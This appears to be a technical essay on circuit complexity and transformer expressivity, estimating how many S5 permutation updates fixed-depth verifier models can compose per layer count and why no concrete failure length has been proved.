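# Input lengths at which NC1-hard checks defeat verifiers of fixed depth

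## Fixed-depth verifiers, state tracking and what NC1-hardness says

A verifier is a model that accepts, rejects or scores something, such as a proof, a code change or a game record. A fixed-depth verifier does this in one forward pass through a set number of layers, without writing any reasoning before its verdict. Many checks require state tracking, which means working out the result of a series of updates, each acting on the state that the previous one left. Complexity theory gives good reason to think that some kinds of state tracking defeat every fixed-depth verifier once the series is long enough. Anyone who relies on such a verifier needs to know how long that is, which is a separate question.

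*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the standard example. Five balls lie in a row, and a document lists swaps between them. The list begins with ball 1 and ball 3, then ball 3 and ball 5, then ball 4 and ball 2. After these three swaps, ball 5 is where ball 1 began, because ball 3 moved there in the first swap and ball 5 replaced it in the second. Checking a claim about where a ball ends up requires no knowledge of the world, only correct tracking of every swap in the document.

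A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, starts by splitting text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A layer then revises all the vectors at once. Its first part, attention, gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions. Its second part, a feedforward network, transforms each position's vector separately. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, and after the last layer the model computes its verdict from the vector at the final position. One run through all these steps is called a forward pass. OLMo 7B has 32 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 80 (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*).

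Each layer computes all positions in parallel. The vector at position 500 after layer 3 depends on the other positions' vectors after layer 2, not on their layer 3 vectors. If one result depends on another from a different position, it must therefore be computed in a later layer. A 32-layer model has 32 sequential rounds of attention, whether the input contains ten updates or ten million. One round can still do a lot, since it processes thousands of positions at once, and for some problems that is enough.

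### Circuits, TC0 and NC1

Circuit theory is the tool for identifying those problems. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates that computes an answer from input bits. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has. Its depth is how many gates a signal passes through on the longest route from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for every length n. Circuit theory studies how size and depth grow with n.

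TC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuit families of constant depth and polynomial size that use threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and tests whether at least (or at most) k of them are 1. Constant depth means that the circuit for a million bits has no more levels than the circuit for ten.

In NC1, depth can grow in proportion to log n, but each gate has only two inputs. TC0 lies inside NC1 because a tree of two-input gates with logarithmic depth can do the counting that one threshold gate does. Most researchers believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, but nobody has proved it.

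### Word problems

State tracking can be described algebraically. A finite monoid is a finite set of updates that includes "do nothing" and in which performing any two updates in order is equivalent to performing a single update from the set. If every update can also be undone, the monoid is a group. The word problem is to find the single update equivalent to a given sequence of updates.

The simplest interesting case is a single light switch. Each update either flips the switch (1) or leaves it alone (0), and the answer is the parity of the string. For example, 0011 contains two flips, so the switch ends where it started. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so it is enough to count them, and parity is in TC0. For each odd k, one gate tests for at least k ones, another tests for at most k, and an AND gate combines the two. A final OR gate combines the results for every k. For inputs of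 any length n, this circuit has three levels and about 1.5n gates.

S5 is the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, and its word problem is the ball problem. Order matters in this problem, but that alone does not make it hard. Barrington (1986), in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, works through the case of three objects. If the objects are the corners of a triangle, every permutation is a rotation, possibly with a flip, and a rotation made after an odd number of flips counts backwards. Two rounds of counting can therefore handle a sequence of any length. The first finds the parity of the flips before each rotation, and the second adds up the rotations modulo 3, with signs set by those parities.

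This works because the group is solvable, meaning that it can be broken down into commutative pieces. The commutator of two updates a and b is the net change from applying a, then b, then undoing a, then undoing b. It is "do nothing" exactly when the order of a and b doesn't matter. The commutators of a group generate a group inside it, and the original group is solvable if repeating this step on each inner group eventually leaves only "do nothing". The permutations of three objects get there in two rounds and those of four objects in three. Barrington showed that the word problem for every solvable group reduces to counting modulo the size of the group, which threshold gates can do. With four balls in the row, the swap list would be an easy problem in this sense.

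With five balls, the procedure shrinks S5 only once, to A5, the group of 60 even permutations (those made with an even number of swaps). It can shrink the group no further because the commutators of A5 generate all of A5 again. A5 is the smallest non-solvable group. Merrill and colleagues compare it with two solvable groups that also have 60 elements, one of them addition modulo 60, so that any difference comes from the group's structure and not from the number of states.

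### Barrington's theorem

Barrington proved that the word problem of every non-solvable finite group is NC1-complete. A problem is NC1-hard if every problem in NC1 reduces to it, and NC1-complete if it is also in NC1. A reduction from problem A to problem B turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a solver for B can be used to solve A. Here, a constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates must be able to compute the reduction. The word problem of S5 is in NC1 because circuits can combine n updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing after about log n levels.

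Permutations of five balls can encode any NC1 computation. A sequence of permutations represents a logical condition if its product leaves the balls in place when the condition is false and equals a fixed five-cycle (a permutation that moves all five balls round in a ring) when it is true. Suppose one sequence represents condition A with the cycle a, and another represents condition B with the cycle b. An AND gate consists of the sequence for A, the sequence for B, the inverse of the first and then the inverse of the second. If either condition is false, its sequence and inverse do nothing, so the other sequence and its inverse cancel. If both are true, the product is the commutator of a and b, and Barrington exhibits two five-cycles whose commutator is also a five-cycle. A NOT gate needs only one extra permutation at the end, which the last step can absorb. Since relabelling the balls turns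 any five-cycle into any other, the construction works for every gate in turn, through the whole circuit.

Each level of the circuit multiplies the length of the sequence by at most 4, so a circuit of depth d becomes at most 4^d permutations. For logarithmic depth this is polynomial in n, which is enough for completeness, but depth 10 already allows about a million permutations. The theorem therefore does not show that short swap lists are hard. It also disproved a conjecture by Borodin and colleagues that a device with a constant number of internal states could not decide in polynomially many steps whether most of its input bits are 1, by showing that five states are enough.

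To show that another task is NC1-hard, one translates the S5 word problem into that task, not the reverse. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) translates a sequence of S5 permutations into a video of at least five objects changing places. The objects all finish where they started exactly when the permutations multiply to the identity, so a model that tracked the objects correctly in every such video, however long, would solve the S5 word problem.

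### The impossibility result and its conditions

What remains is to place transformers on this map. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate any transformer whose internal numbers carry on the order of log n bits on an input of n tokens. Such log-precision transformers therefore solve only problems in TC0. Combined with Barrington's theorem, this gives the result in full:

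If TC0 differs from NC1, then any log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed weights that answers in one forward pass will, at some input length, give a wrong answer on at least one sequence of S5 permutations.

Merrill and colleagues showed that the state-space models S4 and Mamba are also contained in TC0. These models process text recurrently, and many people had expected them to track state better than transformers.

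Each condition matters to some extent. Log n bits of precision are enough for a position to point to any other position, and more bits are unlikely to help much. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that transformers with ordinary softmax attention stay in TC0 even with polynomially many bits. The paper gives an example close to a verifier's work. A transformer can check that a logical formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) is well formed, but deciding whether the formula is true is NC1-complete.

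*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state tracking into four levels, illustrated with operations on program variables: setting a variable once, overwriting it with a new value, updating it from its own value (x = x + 3), and swapping two variables. An idealised log-precision transformer, which splits its attention evenly among the best-matching positions, can solve the first three levels at every length but cannot in general solve the fourth, assuming again that TC0 differs from NC1. Softmax transformers with a fixed number of bits, as on real hardware, are guaranteed to solve only the first level, subject to some details of rounding. A problem's membership in TC0 therefore does not guarantee that a real transformer can solve it. Parity, for example, is in TC0 but belongs to the third level, so a trained model that fails on it is consistent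 with these results.

The proof also assumes a single forward pass. It no longer applies once a model feeds its own output back in as input, and *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) restates the known result that a number of written steps proportional to the input length is enough for S5.

The conjecture implies that a model fails at infinitely many lengths. If it failed at only finitely many, a finite table of answers could correct those failures, and the patched model would still be a constant-depth circuit family. Showing failure at every length beyond some point requires a stronger assumption. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) assumes that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size cannot solve an NC1-complete problem even if they only have to succeed at infinitely many lengths. The basic result also does not measure accuracy, because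 a model counts as failing at length n even if it is wrong on only one of the 120^n possible sequences of n permutations.

The result holds depth fixed while the input length grows without bound. It has the form "for every model there is a length at which it fails", and that length may depend on the model in any way. At any single length, a constant-depth circuit can get every answer right if it is large enough to store them all. Merrill and Sabharwal cautioned in 2022 that their negative results hold for large enough n, and that a transformer may well solve the same problems when n is small. We therefore can't use the argument to determine whether a particular verifier breaks at 20 swaps or at 20 million.

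### Three measures of length

Any specific figure for input length depends on what is counted. Three quantities are called length, and they can differ by orders of magnitude on the same input.

Input length can be counted in tokens or in updates, such as swaps, moves or assignments. The n in the theorems on transformers counts tokens, as do the context limits that developers advertise. Describing one swap of two balls in English takes perhaps six tokens, so 1,000 swaps take about 6,000. Asymptotic theory ignores this constant factor, but it matters when claiming that a particular model fails at a given length. The two units are easy to confuse, even within one paper. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives the lengths of its training sequences in assignments (8 to 256) but the range in which commercial models break down in tokens. Lengths below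 are in updates unless tokens are specified.

The third measure is the length of the longest chain of updates that depend on one another. In the three swaps at the start, the place of ball 5 depends only on the first two. If a document lists 1,000 swaps spread over 200 separate rows of five balls, with five swaps to a row, no question about a single ball depends on more than five swaps. Overwriting also shortens the chain, because when a program sets x to 4, the earlier history of x stops mattering. The hardest sequences in the benchmark just mentioned mix swaps with overwrites, so the chain behind a variable's final value can be shorter than the number of assignments.

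A check with a short chain of dependent steps is easy however long the document is, but a long chain does not necessarily make a check hard. Parity depends on every flip, yet three levels of gates are enough to compute it. Even for n dependent S5 updates, a model does not need n layers. It can use an associative scan, which merges neighbouring updates into blocks and those blocks into larger ones, doubling the length covered with each round.

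## How many updates a given number of layers can compose

An associative scan works because two updates combine into the same single update wherever the balls are. A model can therefore work out what the last four of eight updates would do to any row of balls before it has computed the outcome of the first four, then apply the combined update to that outcome.

### Eight permutations in three rounds

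Five digits describe each update. The first is the place the ball in place 1 moves to, the second is the place the ball in place 2 moves to, and so on. For example, 21345 swaps the balls in places 1 and 2, and 23451 moves every ball one place to the right, with the last ball moving to the front. The table starts with eight updates and combines neighbours until one is left.

| Stage | Updates, in order |
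|---|---|
| Input | 21345, 13245, 23451, 12354, 52341, 14325, 23451, 12435 |
| After round 1 | 31245, 23541, 54321, 24351 |
| After round 2 | 52341, 15342 |
| After round 3 | 25341 |

We combine two entries by following each ball through both. 21345 moves the ball in place 1 to place 2, and 13245 then moves it to place 3, so the combined entry starts with 3. Finding the other four digits the same way gives 31245. Round 2 combines this entry with 23541. The ball from place 1 is now in place 3, and 23541 moves it to place 5, so the result starts with 5. Together, the first four updates only exchange the two end balls.

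The last line gives the combined result of all eight updates. The balls in places 3 and 4 finish where they began, and the other three have exchanged places in a cycle. Following the ball from place 1 one update at a time confirms its result. It goes through places 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 1 and 2, and ends in place 2.

Both methods use seven pairwise combinations. The left-to-right method has to do them one after another, but the scan does them in three rounds because the combinations within a round don't depend on each other. The scan takes four rounds for sixteen updates and ⌈log2 n⌉ rounds for n updates, where the brackets mean rounding up.

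The updates can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. If the second half came before the first, the answer would be 51342 instead of 25341. An operation that allows any grouping is called associative, and doing one update after another is always associative. *Log-Depth Recurrent Language Modeling* (2026) runs a scan with a learned combining operation that need not be associative, and when it isn't, the results depend on the shape of the tree.

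Some checks need every intermediate state. A game record, for example, is valid only if every move was legal when the player made it, so the verifier needs the state of the game after each move. The classical method, which the same paper uses, adds a second pass back down the tree to compute all n running products in O(n) operations and logarithmic depth. A transformer doesn't need the second pass. In round 1, every position combines its own update with the one just before it. It then combines the result with the block ending two positions back in round 2, and with the block ending four positions back in round 3. After three rounds, each of the eight positions holds the product of all updates up to and including its own. This repeats some work, but a transformer runs every position through every layer anyway.

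### Fitting a round into layers

A transformer layer can carry out a round by using attention to fetch the neighbouring block and the feedforward network to combine it with the local one. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) used a parallel algorithm published by Hillis and Steele in 1986 to prove that a transformer can follow T updates with ⌈log2 T⌉ layers, so doubling the number of updates adds one layer. The result holds for any system with a finite number of states, including those with irreversible updates.

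The construction arranges the positions on a circle, so that looking back a fixed number of positions is the same as rotating by a fixed angle. Each layer has two attention heads, which are copies of the attention step with separate weights. One head reads the update stored at the current position. The other uses a rotation to read the update stored 1, 2, 4, 8 or more positions back, depending on the layer.

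The weights depend on T because a larger T puts more positions on the circle. Neighbours then lie closer together, so the rotation angles shrink and the attention has to be sharper to pick out one position. Liu and colleagues bound the largest weight by an expression that grows slightly faster than T. For a thousand updates on five places, the bound is about 29,000. The construction also omits the residual connections of a normal transformer, which add each layer's input to its output. It uses a deeper feedforward network than usual and adds T blank positions before the input.

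In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal objected that a standard transformer may not be able to implement the construction of Liu and colleagues, because it lacks residual connections, uses special position codes and needs separate weights for each length. The separate weights matter less here. The network outputs the state after every update, so weights built for 1,024 updates also give the answer for every shorter list. That doesn't provide one model for all lengths, but it is enough for asking how many updates a given number of layers can compose. The missing residual connections and special position codes are more serious objections.

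Merrill and Sabharwal keep the residual connections, allow the usual normalisation of vectors, and need no special position codes beyond a way to recognise the first token. Their model is still the idealised log-precision transformer with evenly split attention, and each layer can select which coordinates of a vector it reads.

The scan starts with every position active. After one round, only positions 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on remain active, and after two rounds, only 4, 8, 12 and so on. Each active position holds the product of the block that ends there. The model performs two operations in each round.

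To combine two products, an active position finds the nearest earlier active position and fetches its product. The feedforward network looks up the combined product in a table, and the model writes the result into blank coordinates. Layers add to a vector and never overwrite it, so the old products stay there until a later layer subtracts them. All this takes at most four layers.

The other job is to decide which positions stay active. Each position counts the active positions up to and including itself and stays active if the count is even. Averaging over positions gives the count, but checking whether it is even requires division, which takes seven layers in the proof. To divide 7 by 2, for example, position 7 attends to the nearest earlier multiple of 2, which is position 6, and reads its quotient, 3. It then counts the positions with quotient 3, excluding the first. Only position 7 remains,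 so the remainder is 1. With the counting and clean-up, this job takes up to eight layers.

The two jobs run in parallel, so the slower one determines the length of a round. If the model repeats one block of layers with the same weights, the weights can't encode which round is running, so the model needs the general division routine and a round takes eight layers. If every layer has its own weights, the designer can build the round number into them. One layer is then enough to determine which positions are active, and a round takes four layers.

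Few lists have a length that is a power of two. A marker at the end of the input therefore collects the blocks that are left without a partner. With 11 updates it picks up update 11 first, then the product of updates 9 and 10, and at the end the product of the first eight. This can take one round more than ⌈log2 n⌉, and a final layer looks up whether the resulting state is an accepting one. That explains the constants in the two results:

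- 4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 layers if the weights may differ from layer to layer
- 8⌈log2 n⌉ + 9 layers if the model repeats a block of eight

Both results hold for every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a system with finitely many states can recognise. The second result gives a single model whose weights work at any length if it can repeat the block more times for longer inputs, which a fixed-depth verifier can't do. Ordinary language models also have separate weights in every layer, so the first result is the relevant one for them.

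A model that repeats the same layer can do each round with one layer. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that one layer, repeated ⌈log2 n⌉ times, can compose n elements of any finite group, with residual connections and a fixed number of bits per number. The vectors need 3(⌈log2 |G|⌉ + ⌈log2 n + 1⌉) coordinates, where |G| is the size of the group, or 54 for 1,024 permutations of five objects. The vectors grow slightly with n, so each such model still has a maximum length. Merrill and Sabharwal's second result therefore uses eight layers per round to keep the weights completely independent of length, which a verifier of fixed depth doesn't need. *T^2MLR* (2026), which tests a recurrent variant of the transformer on S5, calls the scan with ⌈log2 n⌉ layers the shallowest known solution that transformers can learn.

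Real transformers turn attention scores into weights with softmax, which gives every position some weight, and their hardware rounds every number. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) point out in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that rounding can break constructions that rely on log n bits, even on short inputs and with 32-bit numbers. They built a tree construction that tolerates rounding. Its vectors contain only −1, 0 and 1, with positions written in binary, and its depth and width both grow in proportion to log n. By their estimate, rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, does no harm up to contexts of around 10^38 tokens. So the exponential relation between depth and length does not depend on idealised arithmetic, although the exact constants 4 and 5 might.

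### From layers to lengths

Solving the formulas for length gives the number of updates that a given number of layers can compose. A model with 32 layers has 27 left after subtracting the constant 5, which is enough for six rounds of four layers, covering 2^6 = 64 updates. A model with 80 layers has 75 left, which is enough for 18 rounds, covering 2^18 = 262,144 updates.

These are not the figures in the paper. In their introduction Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 symbols for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80. The numbers come from the same formula without the rounding: 27/4 is 6.75, and 2^6.75 is about 107. But a model can't run three quarters of a round. A string of 107 symbols takes seven rounds and therefore 33 layers, one more than the model has. (With the 33rd layer it could handle 128.)

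Later in the paper, Corollary 1.2 errs in the other direction, understating the length. To avoid rounding brackets, it replaces ⌈log2 n⌉ with log2 n + 1, which gives a length of 2^((d−9)/4) for d layers, or about 53 symbols at 32 layers and 220,000 at 80. This guarantee is valid because log2 n + 1 is never too small, but it is weaker than necessary because log2 n + 1 is usually too large. The better figures to quote from this theorem are 64 symbols at 32 layers and 262,144 at 80.

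For the repeated block, a constant 9 of the 32 layers are taken up, which leaves 23. Each round uses eight layers and doubles the number of updates covered, so two rounds fit and the guarantee covers four updates. At 80 layers, eight rounds fit and it covers 256.

The next table extends this to other depths. Its lengths were calculated from the published formulas and do not appear in the papers. The two named models date from 2024.

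| Layers | 1 per doubling (Liu and colleagues) | 4 per doubling, plus 5 | 8 per doubling, plus 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16.8 million | 16 | 2 |
| 32 (OLMo 7B) | 4.3 billion | 64 | 4 |
| 48 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 16,384 | 64 |
| 80 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 262,144 | 256 |
| 96 | 7.9 × 10^28 | 4.2 million | 1,024 |

All three columns grow exponentially with depth, so in complexity theory they would count as the same result. But a 32-layer verifier can compose only four updates in the slowest-growing column and four billion in the fastest. A list of 1,000 updates takes 10, 45 or 89 layers, depending on the column, and a list of a million takes 20, 85 or 169. At one layer per doubling, 32 layers are enough for any document that anyone is likely to check. At four, a 32-layer model might run out of layers within a single page of swaps, while an 80-layer model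 could still handle a book. The number of layers per doubling therefore matters more than almost anything else about the model, and complexity theory does not give its value.

The small numbers in the table are weak guarantees. Liu and colleagues note that a transformer can also skip the scan and use one layer per update. A 32-layer model can follow 32 updates this way, half of what the four-layer rounds guarantee and eight times what the repeated block guarantees. At 24 layers, this method follows more updates than either of the others guarantees. The entry "4" reflects how many layers one particular proof uses for bookkeeping, so it isn't evidence that a 32-layer transformer has trouble with five swaps.

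For each of these lengths, some set of weights handles every input up to that length. A better set might handle longer inputs, so these lengths don't mark where verifiers fail.

Training also does not reach these lengths. The models that Merrill and Sabharwal trained needed about 4.8 layers per doubling of input length, which is close to the theory, but trained models can do much worse. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), a standard transformer of fixed depth solved S5 only up to six permutations and was at chance from twelve on, even with eight times the training budget. Brösamle and Eckstein say their own result on finite-state systems still overestimates what transformers learn.

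The formulas count symbols, each of which represents one update. If n counts tokens instead, and each swap takes about six, 64 tokens describe only about ten swaps. A good set of weights would avoid this reduction by first gathering the six tokens of each swap into one vector and then running the scan over swaps. Both the 32-layer and the 80-layer model have three layers left after their last full round, so the gathering might fit in those layers if every swap has the same format. If the wording varies, it could need more layers.

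### What width costs, and what it buys

So far we have treated the combining step as a single lookup. That lookup has to fit into the feedforward network, whose width (the number of units it computes in parallel) limits how large the lookup can be.

The simplest way to combine two permutations is to look up the result in a table with an entry for every pair. For S5, the table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. The construction in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* has a feedforward width of |G|² + 6⌈log2 |G|⌉, which is 14,442 for S5, nearly all of it for the table. The table's size soon becomes a problem for larger groups. It has 518,400 entries for the 720 permutations of six objects and about 1.6 billion for the permutations of eight. Allowing updates that overwrite something also enlarges the table. Five states have 5^5 = 3,125 possible updates when irreversible ones are included, so the table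 needs almost ten million entries.

Liu and colleagues avoid the table by storing each update as a list of each state's destination, like the five digits above. The network combines two lists by following each state through both. They give a width of |Q|² + |Q|, where |Q| is the number of states. That is 30 for the five places in the row and 72 for eight places, where the table would need 1.6 billion entries.

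This works because each ball's path depends only on its own place. If some updates are conditional, such as "swap places 1 and 2 if ball 3 is in place 5", following one ball requires tracking others, so the state has to be the whole arrangement. There are 120 arrangements, and the formula gives a width of 14,520, which is still manageable. But a program with ten variables that take ten values each has 10^10 states, for which the formula gives a width of 10^20. The updates of a real program have a lot of structure, and a better construction could probably exploit some of it, but the general result is of no use at that size. A scan is practical only when there is a short description of what a block of updates does to every possible starting state.

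Sometimes it is unclear whether a fixed number of layers can perform the combining step. Merrill and Sabharwal observe that if a transformer with b layers can combine two items, then about b log n layers can combine n of them. Their theorem covers multiplying matrices from a fixed finite set. They leave open whether a transformer of logarithmic depth can multiply even two matrices with arbitrary integer entries.

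Width can also take the form of extra tokens. The same paper proves that 2⌈log2 n⌉ + 18 layers are enough to decide whether a network of n points contains a path from one given point to another. A verifier might face this problem when checking that a conclusion follows from a premise through a chain of links. The model works in rounds, each of which doubles the length of the paths it can detect by testing every possible midpoint between every two points. The formula allows 128 points at 32 layers and 2.1 billion at 80, and the introduction gives these numbers correctly, since no rounding is involved. But to test the midpoints in parallel, the model needs n³ blank tokens after the input. That is 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion, so the number of tokens would limit an 80-layer model before its depth did.

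Extra width can also reduce the number of layers needed, because a round can combine more than two blocks. If each round combines k blocks, the number of rounds falls from about log2 n to log_k n. With four blocks per round, 64 updates take three rounds instead of six.

The width needed again depends on how the model stores an update. A plain table for k blocks of S5 permutations has 120^k entries, which is 1.7 million for three blocks and 207 million for four. Following the balls takes far fewer units. The network has one unit for every route a ball could take, defined by its starting place and its place after each block, and the unit switches on only if every block moves the ball along that route. Two blocks then need 5³ = 125 units, three need 625 and four need 3,125, all of which would fit easily in the feedforward network of a large model. If fetching three neighbours instead of one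 only takes more attention heads, so that a round still fits into four layers, then six rounds cover 4^6 = 4,096 updates. This is a rough estimate, not a theorem, but it suggests that a 32-layer model could go from 64 updates to a few thousand with the width it already has, using two layers per doubling instead of four.

The returns diminish quickly, because each additional block multiplies the number of routes by five but adds less and less to the length per round. Liu and colleagues consider a model that cuts T updates into √T chunks and has each layer process one chunk in a single step. If the model doesn't use the structure of the updates, its width has to grow like the number of possible chunks. For 64 permutations from S5, eight layers would each process eight permutations, and there are 120^8, or about 4 × 10^16, possible chunks.

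*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies feedforward networks without attention, trained to output the product of k group elements. A two-layer network has to compose all k elements at once, and to learn the task perfectly it needs a width on the order of 2^k. That is around a thousand units at k = 10, which is still practical, but more than 10^19 at k = 64. Deeper networks can combine neighbouring pairs and need about log k layers, and the paper constructs such networks explicitly.

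Adding width is therefore a good way to lower the number of layers per doubling by a constant factor, and a factor of two can matter a great deal for a verifier with 32 layers. But width does not replace depth as the input grows. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a fixed-depth transformer stays inside TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with n, so it cannot solve the S5 word problem at every length if TC0 ≠ NC1, as is usually conjectured.

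## Why no failure length has been proved

The tables above list lengths that some set of weights can handle. Finding where failure begins requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no set of weights succeeds. A single wrong answer proves that a particular trained model fails at that length. But the claim that 32 layers are too few for 10,000 permutations covers every 32-layer model of a given size, and nobody has proved such a claim for S5 at any length of practical interest.

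### What the conjecture leaves open

The impossibility result depends on TC0 ≠ NC1, which is far from being proved. Merrill and colleagues point out that nobody has unconditionally placed any polynomial-time problem outside TC0. Nobody has even ruled out that TC0's constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits can solve every problem in NEXP, a class that allows exponentially many steps and nondeterministic guesses.

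If a model's numbers have a constant number of bits, we don't need the conjecture. *Ceiling of a Task* places one forward pass of such a model in AC0, the class of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates but no threshold gates. By a classical theorem, parity is not in AC0. Parity is a special case of the ball problem (each 1 is the same swap and each 0 is no swap), so these models must fail on S5 at some length.

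The parity theorem also gives a lower bound on circuit size. Ignoring constant factors, a circuit with d levels needs 2^(n^(1/(d−1))) gates to compute the parity of n bits. Suppose a verifier has 32 layers and 2^60 gates, and count each layer as one level, although a real layer takes several. The theorem then rules out parity only for inputs of about 60^31 bits or more, which is roughly 10^55. Even a proved separation can therefore give a failure length too large to be useful.

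A proof of TC0 ≠ NC1 would not give a failure length, because at any given length a large enough circuit could still store all the answers. Real models have room to do this only for short inputs. Seven billion parameters of 16 bits each hold about 1.1 × 10^11 bits. The table for products of four S5 permutations has 207 million entries and fits easily, but the table for five has 25 billion entries and, at seven bits per answer, is too big.

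A counting argument gives a failure length of six permutations. There are more possible yes/no questions about a list of six permutations than there are settings of the weights, so for at least one question, no setting gives the right answer on every list. The argument doesn't identify that question, but it can't be about the product, because a 32-layer model can compute the product of six permutations one update at a time. To prove that a model fails on S5, one has to show that it can neither store the answers in its weights nor compute them by any other method.

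The same gap affects how to interpret test results. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* notes that the asymptotic bound does not establish why a model makes errors on finite inputs.

### How fast depth must grow

The scan takes about log n rounds, but this does not prove that log n layers are necessary. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) credits Merrill and Sabharwal with proving that log n layers are both necessary and sufficient for recognising regular languages. Their theorem proves only that they are sufficient. When Merrill and Sabharwal write "necessary and sufficient", they are describing what their models learned in training. Under the conjecture, a constant number of layers is not enough, but a number that grows like log log n might be. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) correctly says that NC1-hardness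 gives no precise information about how quickly the number of layers has to grow.

Circuits need fewer than log n levels if their gates can take any number of inputs. One round can then merge k blocks with the route method from the previous section, using an AND gate for each of the 5^(k+1) routes and OR gates to collect their results. With k = log2 n, there are about 5n^2.3 routes, which is still polynomial, and the number of rounds falls to log n / log log n. For a million updates, k is 20 and the circuit needs five rounds instead of 20.

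Since every NC1 problem reduces to the S5 word problem, polynomial-size circuits of this kind can solve all of NC1 in depth of order log n / log log n. Any proof that log n layers are necessary must therefore assume a limit on width. A transformer of fixed width can't use k = log n, but that rules out only this shortcut, not others.

*Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues, 2024) states a minimum of ⌈log2(n+1)⌉ layers for n state changes, but its theorem assumes that each attention layer reaches only one step further in the graph of dependencies. That assumption is reasonable for the paper's test task, in which numbers point to earlier positions and a model has to read one pointer to find the next. For chains of 15 pointers, the formula gives four layers. The paper's standard models reached 91% accuracy with three layers and needed four or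 five for 100%.

In a list of swaps, by contrast, the next update is always in the next position, so one layer can fetch several neighbours at once. Under the formula, 1,024 updates require 11 layers. If the one-layer rounds of Liu and colleagues each merged four blocks, five layers would be enough, because 4^5 = 1,024.

### Threshold circuits of nearly linear size

One could also try to show that circuits for S5 need many wires, the connections between gates. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that a threshold circuit of depth d needs about n^(1+c^−d) wires to compute the parity of n bits, with c about 2.41. This bound also applies to S5, because parity is a special case of the S5 problem. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) reports that the best known bounds for TC0 still have this form.

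The bound weakens very quickly with depth. For a million bits, ignoring constant factors, it requires 2.7 million wires at depth 3 and 1.002 million at depth 10. At depth 32 it exceeds a million by less than one wire. Chen and colleagues note that simulating a single attention layer already takes on the order of n² wires, which is a trillion for a million tokens, so bounds of this size exclude no transformer.

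A slightly better lower bound on circuit size would be enough to separate TC0 from NC1. Allender and Koucký (2008) proved in *Amplifying Lower Bounds by Means of Self-Reducibility* that, for many problems in NC1, polynomial-size TC0 circuits exist exactly when TC0 circuits with n^(1+ε) wires exist for every ε > 0.

A proof that the S5 word problem needs n^1.01 wires at every constant depth would also prove TC0 ≠ NC1. Suppose constant-depth circuits with m³ wires could multiply m permutations. To multiply n of them, we could cut the list into blocks of length m = n^(1/10), multiply each block, and repeat with the results until one permutation is left. This takes ten rounds, so the depth is ten times as large but still constant. The first round has n/m blocks with m³ wires each, or n^1.2 wires in total, and later rounds need fewer. Shorter blocks bring the exponent as close to 1 as we like,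 so the n^1.01 lower bound would rule out the m³ circuits, and the same argument works for any other polynomial size.

The known bound falls short because its exponent approaches 1 as depth grows. Chen and colleagues mention that improving it to n^(1+1/d) wires would be a breakthrough. At depth 10 and a million inputs, the improved bound would be four million wires instead of 1.002 million. A bound of the existing form would also be enough if its constant c were sufficiently close to 1.

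Such a bound would also imply a high error rate. *Uniform Derandomization from Pathetic Lower Bounds* uses the fact that the product of any list of S5 permutations can be computed from the product of a random list. Between every two adjacent permutations, we insert a random permutation and its inverse, and we add one more random permutation at the end. Merging each original permutation with the insertions next to it gives a uniformly random list of the original length. Undoing the last random permutation in the new list's product recovers the original product.

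A model that is right on 90% of random lists could therefore answer every list by a majority vote over many disguised versions of it. Threshold circuits can do the disguising and voting in constant depth. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, a fixed-depth model's accuracy on random lists must fall to about 50% or below at some length, which is much worse than missing one list in 120^n.

### Bounds for transformers without a conjecture

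Chen and colleagues proved the first unconditional lower bound for decoder-only transformers with more than one layer. In a decoder, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in nearly all large language models. The bound is for a task in which the model must apply L functions in sequence, each to the previous result and part of a query. The prompt lists each function as a table, starting with the largest, and ends with the query.

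The proof treats the model as a group of players who each hold part of the prompt and exchange messages once per layer. With H attention heads, d coordinates per head and p bits per coordinate, a player's messages can carry only about 2Hdp bits per token it holds. The players with the large tables never see the query, so they can't tell which entries matter. The proof constructs many tables that produce identical messages, so the last player can't answer correctly for all of them.

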